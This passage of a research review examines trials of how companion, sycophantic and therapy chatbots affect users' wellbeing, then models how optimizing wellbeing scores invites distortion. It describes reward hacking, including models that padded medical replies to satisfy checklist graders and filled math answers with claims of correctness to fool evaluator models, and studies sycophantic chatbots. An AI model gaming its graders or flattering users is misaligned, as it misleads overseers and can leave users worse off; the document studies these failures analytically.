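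The trial also included a behavioral test of attachment. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned nothing extra. 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as in the single-session trial. People with relationship-seeking AI were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding AI, because goodbyes were also common with the coldest version of the AI. This test supports the claim that attachment grows with exposure, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials. It gives less support to the claim that warmth causes attachment.

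Kirk and colleagues then estimated each person's own trends:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They see signals of dependency in the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less. They would expect one more person to show this pattern for every 23 people given relationship-seeking AI instead of relationship-avoiding AI. They would expect one more for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with relationship-seeking AI instead of politics with relationship-avoiding AI.

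The difference between the randomized groups is better evidence that relationship-seeking AI causes liking and wanting to diverge than the overall figure of 23.0% is. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both by chance. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting still tended to move together. The classification also ignores the size of each trend, so someone whose ratings barely changed could count as showing signs of dependency.

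### Mood and mental health

People who discussed emotional topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. Relationship-seeking AI left them feeling slightly better than relationship-avoiding AI did, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

To measure longer-term wellbeing, the researchers used the WHO-5 and established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection. They combined the answers into a score for emotional health and a score for social health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking AI on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a tiny average effect, though losses for some people could have cancelled out gains for others.

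Emotional conversations produced a similar gap. People who had them relied on the AI more than people who discussed policy, and at first they liked it more. After four weeks, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of the policy group. People who had only one session reported about the same emotional health as those who discussed their feelings, and worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. This comparison wasn't randomized, but it suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

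A hedonist would count the better mood after each conversation as a real gain, though it was small and its duration is unknown. A company relying on data it can collect inside the app, such as ratings and signs of attachment, would have seen a success that the health questionnaires did not show.

### Following advice without lasting gains

People might benefit more from an AI's advice than from its company. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had.

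People who discussed a problem had temporarily lower wellbeing after the conversation, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it. At the follow-up, they were doing no better or worse than people who had talked about hobbies. Whether people follow advice would therefore be a poor measure of whether it improved their lives, even though following it seems to show that an assistant is useful.

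In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following advice, so the two groups differed by only 16 percentage points on the behavior meant to distinguish them. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either was better off than people who hadn't.

Giving the AI personal information about the user raised advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who got personalized advice also reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up than those who got generic advice, so the two measures moved together in this comparison.

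### Three weeks of flattery

Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiments in the previous section measured the effects of a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial. The researchers recruited 1,400 Americans and analyzed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that agreement could do some harm.

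Compared with people who used the neutral version, those who used the sycophantic AI found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and felt more understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

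People in the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think their standard of comparison changed. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, this gap was 0.13 points, and the narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. If that explanation is right, the friendships may be as good as before, but people judge them more harshly. Someone who thinks wellbeing depends on being satisfied with one's life would still count this as a loss.

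The drop is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so other researchers should try to reproduce it. The sycophantic version had no detectable effect on people's broader emotional wellbeing.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people felt more understood by the sycophantic and neutral AIs as the weeks went on, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood over time. The trials used different models and topics, and one measured this feeling after each conversation while the other measured it once a week. We can't tell which of these differences matters, so developers shouldn't assume that feeling understood always grows or always fades.

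### Personalization and heavy use

In a shorter study, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One version of the AI had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user based on a long survey, and a third had no prior information about the user. People felt closer to the AI each day and rated it as more competent and useful, but at about the same rate with all three versions. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory mostly had no effect.

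Personalization created a gap between what people reported and what they did, which a developer relying on a questionnaire would have missed. People whose AI remembered them didn't describe their conversations as more intimate, but the number of personal details in their messages grew faster from day to day.

After the five days, people in the memory and no-information groups said they felt less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose AI used a survey profile reported no such decline in comfort asking friends and experts. Everyone in the study used an AI, so we don't know how answers would have changed without one.

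In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In the first version of the paper, voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, after adjusting for how long they used it.

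That adjustment is a problem because the voices made people talk longer. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matches typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which partly undoes the randomization. In a revised version of the paper, the researchers report no significant effects of the conditions they assigned.

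Heavier daily use of the chatbot still correlated with more loneliness, more dependence on it and less socializing at the end of the month, even after the researchers accounted for participants' starting levels. Anthropic's survey of Claude users found almost no link between use and wellbeing, so this pattern may depend on the product, the users or the measures. It may also arise because people talk to a chatbot more when they are having a bad month.

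On average, Fang's participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. These two measures would normally move in opposite directions. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the end of a holiday could explain both changes.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away from 625 American ChatGPT users, whereas the usual design gives people a chatbot. Most of the participants used AI assistants mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in the treatment group and one day in the control group.

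Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group without AI. That group also reported seeing people in person more often and having more social support. Their mood, general psychological wellbeing and time spent working did not detectably change. Some wrote that they had asked family members for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of asking an AI.

An assistant can therefore affect someone's social life without trying to be a friend, and a developer tracking only mood would not notice. An objective list theorist who values friendship would care about the extra contact even though people didn't feel happier overall. A hedonist would ask whether less loneliness eventually makes people feel better, and two weeks may be too short to tell.

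Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel less isolated. But a general wish to report improvement doesn't explain the results well, because mood didn't improve. A more serious problem is that about 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. An analysis that gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out produced similar results. About a fifth of those in the two-week group who finished also used AI when they weren't supposed to, which would usually make the measured effect smaller than the effect of stopping completely.

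Two weeks after the experiment ended, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations. The people who had gone without AI also said they were using it less than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use didn't differ significantly between the groups. This makes self-reported use a weak check on actual use, whether people overestimated how much their habits had changed or the records were too variable to show a modest difference.

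*Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of Character.AI users, also found that heavier chatbot use at the end of the year was associated with less time spent with people in person and lower wellbeing. Users who talked with chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, but heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later.

This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The survey measured in-person time only in the second round, together with the later measures of chatbot use and wellbeing, so it can't show which came first. Only 37.1% of participants returned, and people with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return. The raw average could therefore fall between the two rounds even if nobody had become less happy.

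### Apps designed to help

The chatbots in these trials were general assistants, companions or experimental variants. Apps built to improve wellbeing might do better, and the evidence for some of them is encouraging.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish with 486 students at three American colleges. Its chatbot asks students how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests activities such as journaling, walking or complimenting someone. Half got the app for six weeks, and the rest were on a waiting list.

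By the sixth week, students with the app reported positive affect 0.33 standard deviations higher than students without it. They also gained more in resilience and belonging, and their loneliness fell faster. Mindfulness declined among students without the app but held steady among those with it, as did flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships. Negative affect, depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

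Sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their social lives, but students using Flourish felt that they belonged more. One plausible reason is that the app sends its users to other people. That would also make it hard to judge by minutes of use, since students used it for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

The control group makes the results harder to interpret because students on a waiting list know they are missing out, and students with a new app may expect to improve. Flourish also teaches people to notice and name their feelings, which could change how they report them. Most of the significant results had *p*-values between .02 and .05, close to the conventional threshold. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares. An independent trial comparing Flourish with an ordinary chatbot would help clarify the results.

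Therapy chatbots have been tested more often. Many use cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change unhelpful habits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found that they reduced depression symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies with 1,301 people, but their effect on anxiety was close to zero across eight studies with 1,161 people. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review, found mixed results for anxiety across 14 studies. It reports an early trial in which students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks had a larger drop in depression than students who only received information, by about 0.44 standard deviations, but no difference in anxiety.

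These results also depend on self-report, so some of the improvement may come from patients wanting to please. But such patients would probably have reported less anxiety as well as less depression. Only the depression scores fell, which suggests that the chatbots had a more specific effect.

The benefit is less certain for chatbots built on large language models, because many of the earlier ones followed scripts or chose from prepared replies. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies with adolescents and young adults, found a similar overall effect on depression (−0.43). The estimate for generative chatbots was potentially large but too imprecise to be statistically significant. *The Digital Mirror* cites a month-long trial by Heinz and colleagues of a generative therapy chatbot with 210 patients. Depression and anxiety improved more with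 the chatbot than in a waiting-list group, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having something to talk to.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone, a design that can separate these explanations. But with about 60 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and most of these chatbots have smaller effects.

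Therapy chatbots may look better than the companion chatbots in Kirk's study partly because of who used them. People with symptoms of depression have more room to improve than a cross-section of British adults. The two sets of results are compatible, and neither is evidence that a chatbot people enjoy will also treat depression.

### The gaps side by side

The table shows the direction of each result. A dash means that the study did not measure the outcome or that its results don't allow a clear comparison.

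| Study and comparison | Ratings of the AI, attachment or reliance | Mood | Social life | Broader wellbeing or mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking vs. relationship-avoiding AI | Up; helpfulness unchanged | Up, then fading | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Luettgau and colleagues: advice vs. hobby chat | Advice-following up | – | – | Briefly down, then unchanged |
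| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic vs. neutral AI | Up | Up after chats | Satisfaction down; time unchanged | Unchanged |
| Akbulut and colleagues: day five vs. day one | Up | – | Comfort asking people for advice down in two of three groups | – |
| Fang and colleagues: heavier vs. lighter users | Dependence up | – | Loneliness up; socializing down | – |
| Zhao and colleagues: two weeks vs. one day without AI | – | Unchanged | Loneliness down; contact up | Unchanged |
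| *Living with AI Companions*: heavier vs. lighter sustained use | – | – | Time in person down | Down |
| Cachia and colleagues: Flourish vs. waiting list | – | Positive up; negative unchanged | Loneliness down; belonging up | Flourishing up; depression and anxiety unchanged |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots vs. controls | – | – | – | Depression down; anxiety unchanged |

The best-supported gap is between how people respond to an AI and how they are doing more generally. In Kirk's and Ibrahim's trials, a warmer or more flattering AI got better ratings but did not improve broader wellbeing, and Luettgau's trial had a similar result for advice-following. Some of this gap is expected because a few minutes of conversation a day should change someone's opinion of a chatbot more than it changes their mental health. For the same reason, a developer can greatly improve users' opinion of a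 chatbot without affecting their mental health.

Social life and mood also diverged in more than one trial, but in different ways. Giving up AI increased social contact without changing mood, while flattery from AI improved people's mood after conversations but lowered their satisfaction with other people. In the therapy trials, depression repeatedly fell while anxiety did not.

Only Kirk's trial found a growing gap between liking and wanting, and nobody has yet shown that it lasts beyond four weeks. Only Ibrahim's trial found lower satisfaction with other people without any change in the time spent with them. The gap between positive and negative affect comes only from the Flourish trial. Researchers compared self-reports with records in just two of these studies. Akbulut's participants disclosed more than their answers suggested, while Zhao's may have cut back less than they said.

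## When do several measures resist distortion better than one?

A developer who optimized for both ratings and scores on a mental health questionnaire would have had less reason to pick the warmer or more flattering chatbots in Kirk's and Ibrahim's trials. But combining measures helps only if whatever inflates one measure leaves some of the others unchanged.

### Averaging nine measures

In the one-measure model from the first section, a system divides a fixed budget of effort between real improvement $w$ and distortion $b$ to maximize the score $w+kb$. When $k=3$, $w$ is 0.32.

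Suppose the developer replaces the score with the average of nine measures, but one distortion raises all nine. For example, users might give higher answers to nine questions about satisfaction, purpose and mood if the chatbot has just asked them to list the good things in their lives. Each measure equals $w+3b$, so the average does too, and $w$ stays at 0.32.

Now suppose each measure needs its own distortion. With $n$ measures, the budget and the average become

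$$w^2+b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2=1, \qquad \text{average}=w+\frac{k}{n}(b_1+\dots+b_n).$$

A unit of any one distortion now raises the average by only $k/n$, because it affects one measure out of $n$. The average rises fastest if the system puts $k/n$ units into each distortion for every unit of real improvement. Scaling that to fit the budget gives

$$w=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n(k/n)^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2/n}}.$$

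With $k=3$ and $n=9$, this is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, more than twice the real improvement from one measure.

Most real collections of measures fall between these cases. If the nine measures form $g$ equal groups, and one distortion raises everything in a group, the same calculation gives $w=1/\sqrt{1+k^2/g}$. With three groups of three, $w=0.50$. The benefit of using several measures therefore depends on how many separate distortions the system needs to raise them all, and it may need only one to raise every score on a long questionnaire.

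Questions that a chatbot asks in its own window probably belong to one group, because the conversation before them could distort all the answers. A friend's report and a record of evenings spent with other people would mostly have to be distorted in different ways. A multitrait-multimethod matrix can show which measures share a method, but only before anyone optimizes for them.

### Many small distortions can do more harm

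So far, distortion has only wasted effort. If each unit of distortion also lowers wellbeing by $h=0.5$ units, the net change in wellbeing with one measure is −0.16, as in the first section. With nine separate distortions, each is $(3/9)/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.24. They total 2.12, so the net change is $0.71-0.5\times2.12=-0.35$.

| What the system optimizes | Real improvement $w$ | Total distortion | Score | Net change in wellbeing |
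|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measure | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3.16 | −0.16 |
| Average of nine, one shared distortion | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3.16 | −0.16 |
| Average of nine, separate distortions | 0.71 | 2.12 | 1.41 | −0.35 |

Real improvement has more than doubled, but users are worse off. The budget counts the square of each distortion, so nine small ones use up less of it than one large one with the same total. The general formula for the net change is

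$$w-h(b_1+\dots+b_n)=\frac{1-hk}{\sqrt{1+k^2/n}}.$$

Adding measures shrinks the denominator without changing the numerator, so it increases the gain when $hk$ is below 1 and the loss when $hk$ is above 1, as it is in the table. For example, with $h=0.2$, going from one measure to nine raises the gain from 0.13 to 0.28.

This result assumes that the harms add up. A chatbot that flatters a user, talks them out of seeing a doctor and fills their calendar with dull parties has probably done three separate kinds of damage. But if the harm depended only on the effort put into distortion, $\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}$, the harm from nine separate distortions would be $0.5\times0.71$, leaving a net gain of 0.35. A developer can't tell from the scores which case applies.

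### Taking the lowest score

A developer can also reward the system for its lowest score. Suppose there are three measures, and the system can distort only one of them, again with $k=3$. The average score is $w+(3/3)b$, or $w+b$, so a system rewarded for the average divides its effort equally between real improvement and distortion, and $w$ is 0.71. The lowest score is $w$, because the other two measures record only real improvement. Distortion doesn't raise the lowest score, so a system rewarded for that score puts all its effort into real improvement, and $w$ reaches 1.

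Taking the minimum has no advantage over the average if the system can distort all three measures. If each measure has its own distortion, the system raises all three equally, and both methods give a $w$ of 0.50. If the measures share one distortion, both give 0.32. The minimum helps only if at least one measure can't be distorted or is much harder to distort than the others.

To see how much harder, suppose the three values of $k$ are 3, 3 and 0.5. Raising the minimum by $t$ through distortion takes $t/k_i$ units on each measure, which leads to

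$$w=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/S}}, \qquad S=\frac{1}{3^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\frac{1}{0.5^2}=4.22.$$

This gives 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the average. The hardest measure to distort has the most influence on the minimum, while the easiest ones have the most influence on the average.

Using the minimum of several measures also has drawbacks. The measures need a common scale, since nobody can say whether a 6 for life satisfaction is lower than three evenings with friends. If a sound measure barely responds to anything a chatbot does, a low score on it would keep the reward low whatever the chatbot did. A minimum also doesn't let a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. A student who sees less of her friends for a year to finish a degree she cares about would get a low score, although a desire theorist might say that her life is going well.

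*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares similar ways of combining scores for medical advice. Developers sometimes train a language model by having another model check each reply against a list of criteria, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria the reply meets. When the researchers trained a small open model this way, its checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to meet the criteria that were easy to satisfy. When told "My baby has a fever," it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care.

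The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the reply met every criterion in it. For pass-or-fail criteria, this is the same as taking the minimum within each group. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also withheld credit when a reply had a serious failure such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the checklist. The untrained model still scored far higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1, partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what the checklist asked for. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so this isn't a direct test of what doctors would think.

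*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly finds that a fixed weighted sum of rewards can steer training toward the easier ones, even when each reward is meaningful. A wellbeing score that added up mood, friendships and health would probably push a chatbot toward improving mood, which it can change within minutes.

### Parts of life that no measure covers

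In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. If the tasks compete for the workers' time, paying for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. Teachers paid for higher test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When the unmeasured tasks matter enough, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure the other tasks accurately.

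Leaving wellbeing scores out of training would be the chatbot equivalent of a fixed wage. That is sensible only if the chatbot already treats its users reasonably well, just as a fixed wage works only for people who will do a decent job without a bonus. A chatbot can neglect unmeasured qualities without intending to deceive anyone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, lists this under-investment as one form of reward hacking and notes that it can happen without a malicious agent.

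*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is therefore 5 of each, for a total of 20.

Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the platform maximizes the sum of only $J$ of them. It drives the others to zero and ends with $\sqrt{100/J}$ of each one it measures, for a total of $10\sqrt{J}$:

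| Attributes in the score | Final total value | Change if the platform starts with 4 of each (total 16) | Change if it starts with 4.5 of each (total 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −6.0 | −8.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −1.9 | −3.9 |
| 3 | 17.3 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 20.0 | +4.0 | +2.0 |

A score that covers more of what matters always improves the final result here. But the better things are at the start, the more the score has to cover to keep optimization from doing harm.

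The example also illustrates two conditions that Neth proposes. Under Minimal Balance, the best possible world contains more than the minimum of some unmeasured good, so fully optimizing the measures can't reach it. This holds here whenever the score leaves something out. Actual Balance, the stronger condition described in the first section, holds when losing some unmeasured good entirely would leave things worse than they are now. It holds for a platform that starts at 18, because the total can't exceed 17.3 once any attribute reaches zero. It fails for one that starts at 16, yet a score with only two attributes still does harm there, so Actual Balance is sufficient for eventual harm but not necessary.

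Neth prefers these conditions to the one that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used, which applies only if there is no limit to how bad things can get. Neth also points out that a set of measures can miss whatever nobody knows how to measure. Even a score that leaves nothing out may still be unsafe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) identifies conditions under which optimization can be catastrophic even though the AI's objective includes every attribute that people care about.

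### Combining several reward models

The best evidence about combining measures comes from experiments on reward models, also called preference models, which predict the reply people would choose. Researchers can control the optimization pressure in these experiments and compare the model's score with a better standard, though the experiments don't measure anyone's wellbeing.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a large reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. One method they tested, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ replies and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. For this method, the large model's score followed the curve

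$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the replies have moved from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $\alpha/\beta$, so going twice as far as the best point wipes out the whole gain. Regressional Goodhart with simple bell-shaped error can't explain the fall.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a much larger stand-in for human judgment. The paper derived a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the reward model, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

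In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) replaced the single reward model with five, trained on the same data from different random starting settings. When they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of that data, optimizing the average score under best-of-$n$ still led to a decline. Optimizing the minimum score did not, nor did optimizing the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five. The toy model predicts this result if the errors are mostly separate, so that at least one of the five usually scores an answer correctly.

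Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results using real human preferences. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when each member was pretrained separately on general text. But sometimes every member rewarded the same distortion. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers, and models trained to write factually accurate summaries made them too short. Taking the minimum score worked less well than the other ways of combining scores, perhaps because often no member was reliable. Coste's results may have been better partly because the labels came from a reward model, so the ensemble couldn't pick up habits that human raters share.

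The reward models in Eisenstein's experiment differed in accuracy on ordinary test data by less than a percentage point on average, but they disagreed much more about replies from a language model trained to score well on one of them. Wellbeing questionnaires with equally good validation statistics could likewise perform very differently once a chatbot optimizes for them.

### Agreement can't reveal a shared error

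Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit of adding measures. If $J$ measures have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent measures. Nine measures with a correlation of .5 are worth only 1.8, and no number of such measures is worth more than 2. The errors in this formula are ones that already exist, whereas $b$ in the toy model is effort the system chooses to spend. Both calculations lead to the same advice, which is to look for measures that fail in different ways. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that ensembles eliminate independent errors but not shared mistakes.

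Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose nine self-reports all rise by one point. Everyone's life may have improved by one point, or people may just have changed what they mean by the numbers. Both possibilities produce the same nine scores and the same disagreement among them, so penalizing disagreement doesn't protect against a scale shift that affects every question.

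In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it when evaluator models judged its answers correct. Its accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to fill its solutions with statements that the answer had to be right. Averaging the judgments of four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Showing an evaluator the true answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented it.

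Wellbeing research has no set of known correct answers, so developers can't copy this remedy directly. The closest substitute is probably expensive evidence about a small sample of users, such as long interviews or reports from people who know them. But this outside standard has errors too, and Afrin and Shihab show that random error in it looks just like an error that all the measures share. A developer could therefore blame sound measures for errors in the interviews. Using two outside standards with unrelated errors solves this problem in principle.

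### Constraints on training

A developer can limit how the system raises its reward instead of adding another measure, usually by penalizing it for moving too far from the original model's replies. In Gao's experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping the training early, and it didn't improve true quality at a given distance from the original model. Coste's ensembles needed only a small penalty to prevent a decline during reinforcement learning. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger and noticeably reduced performance. In the experiments on medical advice, a stronger penalty restored the physicians' scores only when it also stopped the model from learning. Such a penalty mainly reduces optimization pressure, which is useful if a measure works under light pressure.

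Developers can also cap each reward. In 2023 Ted Moskovitz and colleagues trained a language model on several rewards at once, using constraints to keep it from raising any reward past the point where further increases stopped helping. That point depended on how the rewards were correlated, so a cap on life satisfaction that works with one set of measures may not work with another.

Floors prevent other measures from falling while one rises. The recommendation platform starts with 4 of each attribute, and its score includes two of them. If it must keep the other two at 4, they use 32 of the 100 units, and the remaining 68 allow 5.83 of each measured attribute. Total value then rises from 16 to 19.7. Without the floors, it would fall to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in general that raising some attributes while holding all the others constant can't lower total value. Neth objects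 that developers may be unable to hold constant what they can't measure.

A floor has the same weakness as a minimum. For example, a companion app required to maintain the number of messages its users send to friends could write the messages itself.

### Held-out measures

A held-out measure plays no part in training, so the system has no direct incentive to distort it. If a chatbot has improved people's lives, other measures that respond to the same improvement should rise too. A gain that appears only on the trained measure suggests distortion. The problem with the medical advice came to light because only the checklist score improved.

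In the toy model, comparing the trained measure with a held-out one can show how distortable the trained one is. Suppose the held-out measure is on the same scale and records only $w$. The trained score is $\sqrt{1+k^2}$ and the held-out score is $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, so the trained score is $1+k^2$ times as large. With $k=3$, the scores are 3.16 and 0.32, a ratio of 10. A system that put all its effort into real improvement would score 1 on both.

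The held-out score is still positive at 0.32, but the net change in wellbeing with $h=0.5$ is −0.16. A small rise on a held-out measure therefore doesn't prove that users are better off, unless the measure also reflects the harm the distortion causes.

If the held-out measure stays flat, it may just be insensitive. A month of slightly better moods may not change the answers to a questionnaire about depression. A flat result is much stronger evidence of distortion if the measure has detected real improvements of a similar size before.

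Two measures of wellbeing may both rise because they share a distortion. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers trained two reward models on separate sets of preferences, optimized against one and checked the result with the other. The two models had the same initial training, so the check may have understated the distortion. Similarly, a developer who trains a chatbot to raise users' life satisfaction scores, then checks the result by asking whether their lives feel worthwhile, could miss a distortion that affects both answers.

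A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer releases whichever version of a chatbot scores highest on it, the measure has become a target for selection.

An experiment on AI models illustrates why agreement between measures doesn't rule out a shared distortion, whether or not the models feel anything. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), the Center for AI Safety optimized texts and images so that a model would choose them over alternatives. The model's ratings of its own happiness and the tone of its replies also shifted, although the optimization targeted neither. The Center takes this as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying state. It does suggest that the optimization affected more than the measure it targeted. But one of the optimized texts describes warm sunlight, laughing children and fresh bread, and a model that continues in the same cheerful style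 would score higher on all three measures. The philosopher Williams argues in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) that current experiments don't adequately separate pleasure in AI models from preferences or role-play. To rule out a shared distortion, the researchers would need a held-out measure that cheerful language alone can't raise.

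## How can a developer measure wellbeing without corrupting the measure?

A developer with a reasonable measure of users' wellbeing can train a chatbot on it, or use it only to check the trained chatbot. Training on the measure improves lives directly if the measure stays accurate under optimization pressure. Checking puts less pressure on the measure, but the chatbot then helps people only if the rest of its training happens to teach it to.

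Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests that organizations can often measure performance without rewarding it. A manager can use performance figures to pair strong employees with struggling ones rather than to set bonuses, which gives everyone less reason to game the figures. This restraint is hard to maintain, though. Researchers validated the phonics check used in British schools as a way to find children at risk of reading problems, and officials soon used it to grade teachers and schools. A company that surveyed its users' wellbeing would be similarly tempted to use the results whenever it chose between two versions of a product.

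Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers should use evidence about long-term effects to train models as well as to check them. They say this evidence usually arrives after a company has built its model and rarely influences training, so models keep learning from users' immediate reactions. But they also say that diary studies and long-running panels don't scale well, and that so much else happens in people's lives that researchers struggle to trace a change to a particular behavior of a model. Recommender systems are a discouraging precedent. When platforms realized that clicks were a poor guide to what people valued, they began optimizing for "long-term value," but mostly measured it by whether people kept using the platform.

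### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

In *Position*, Ashton Anderson and colleagues argue for an opt-in wellbeing mode and describe how developers might train one. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. Days or weeks after a conversation, the developer would ask them about outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress toward goals. The developer would first use the answers only for evaluation and later, "where validated," for training.

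Delayed answers are scarce, so the paper suggests three other signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Markers in single replies, such as whether a reply helps the user live with uncertainty or keeps emotional support separate from agreement. Researchers would first have to show that these markers predict outcomes that matter.
2. A value model, which predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user.
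3. Comparisons of whole conversations, in which training favors those that left people with less regret. The developer has to wait for the outcomes.

For example, a user might keep asking why someone they are dating is slow to reply. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from accepting that the person may not be interested, but a rater judging each answer separately would not mark it down.

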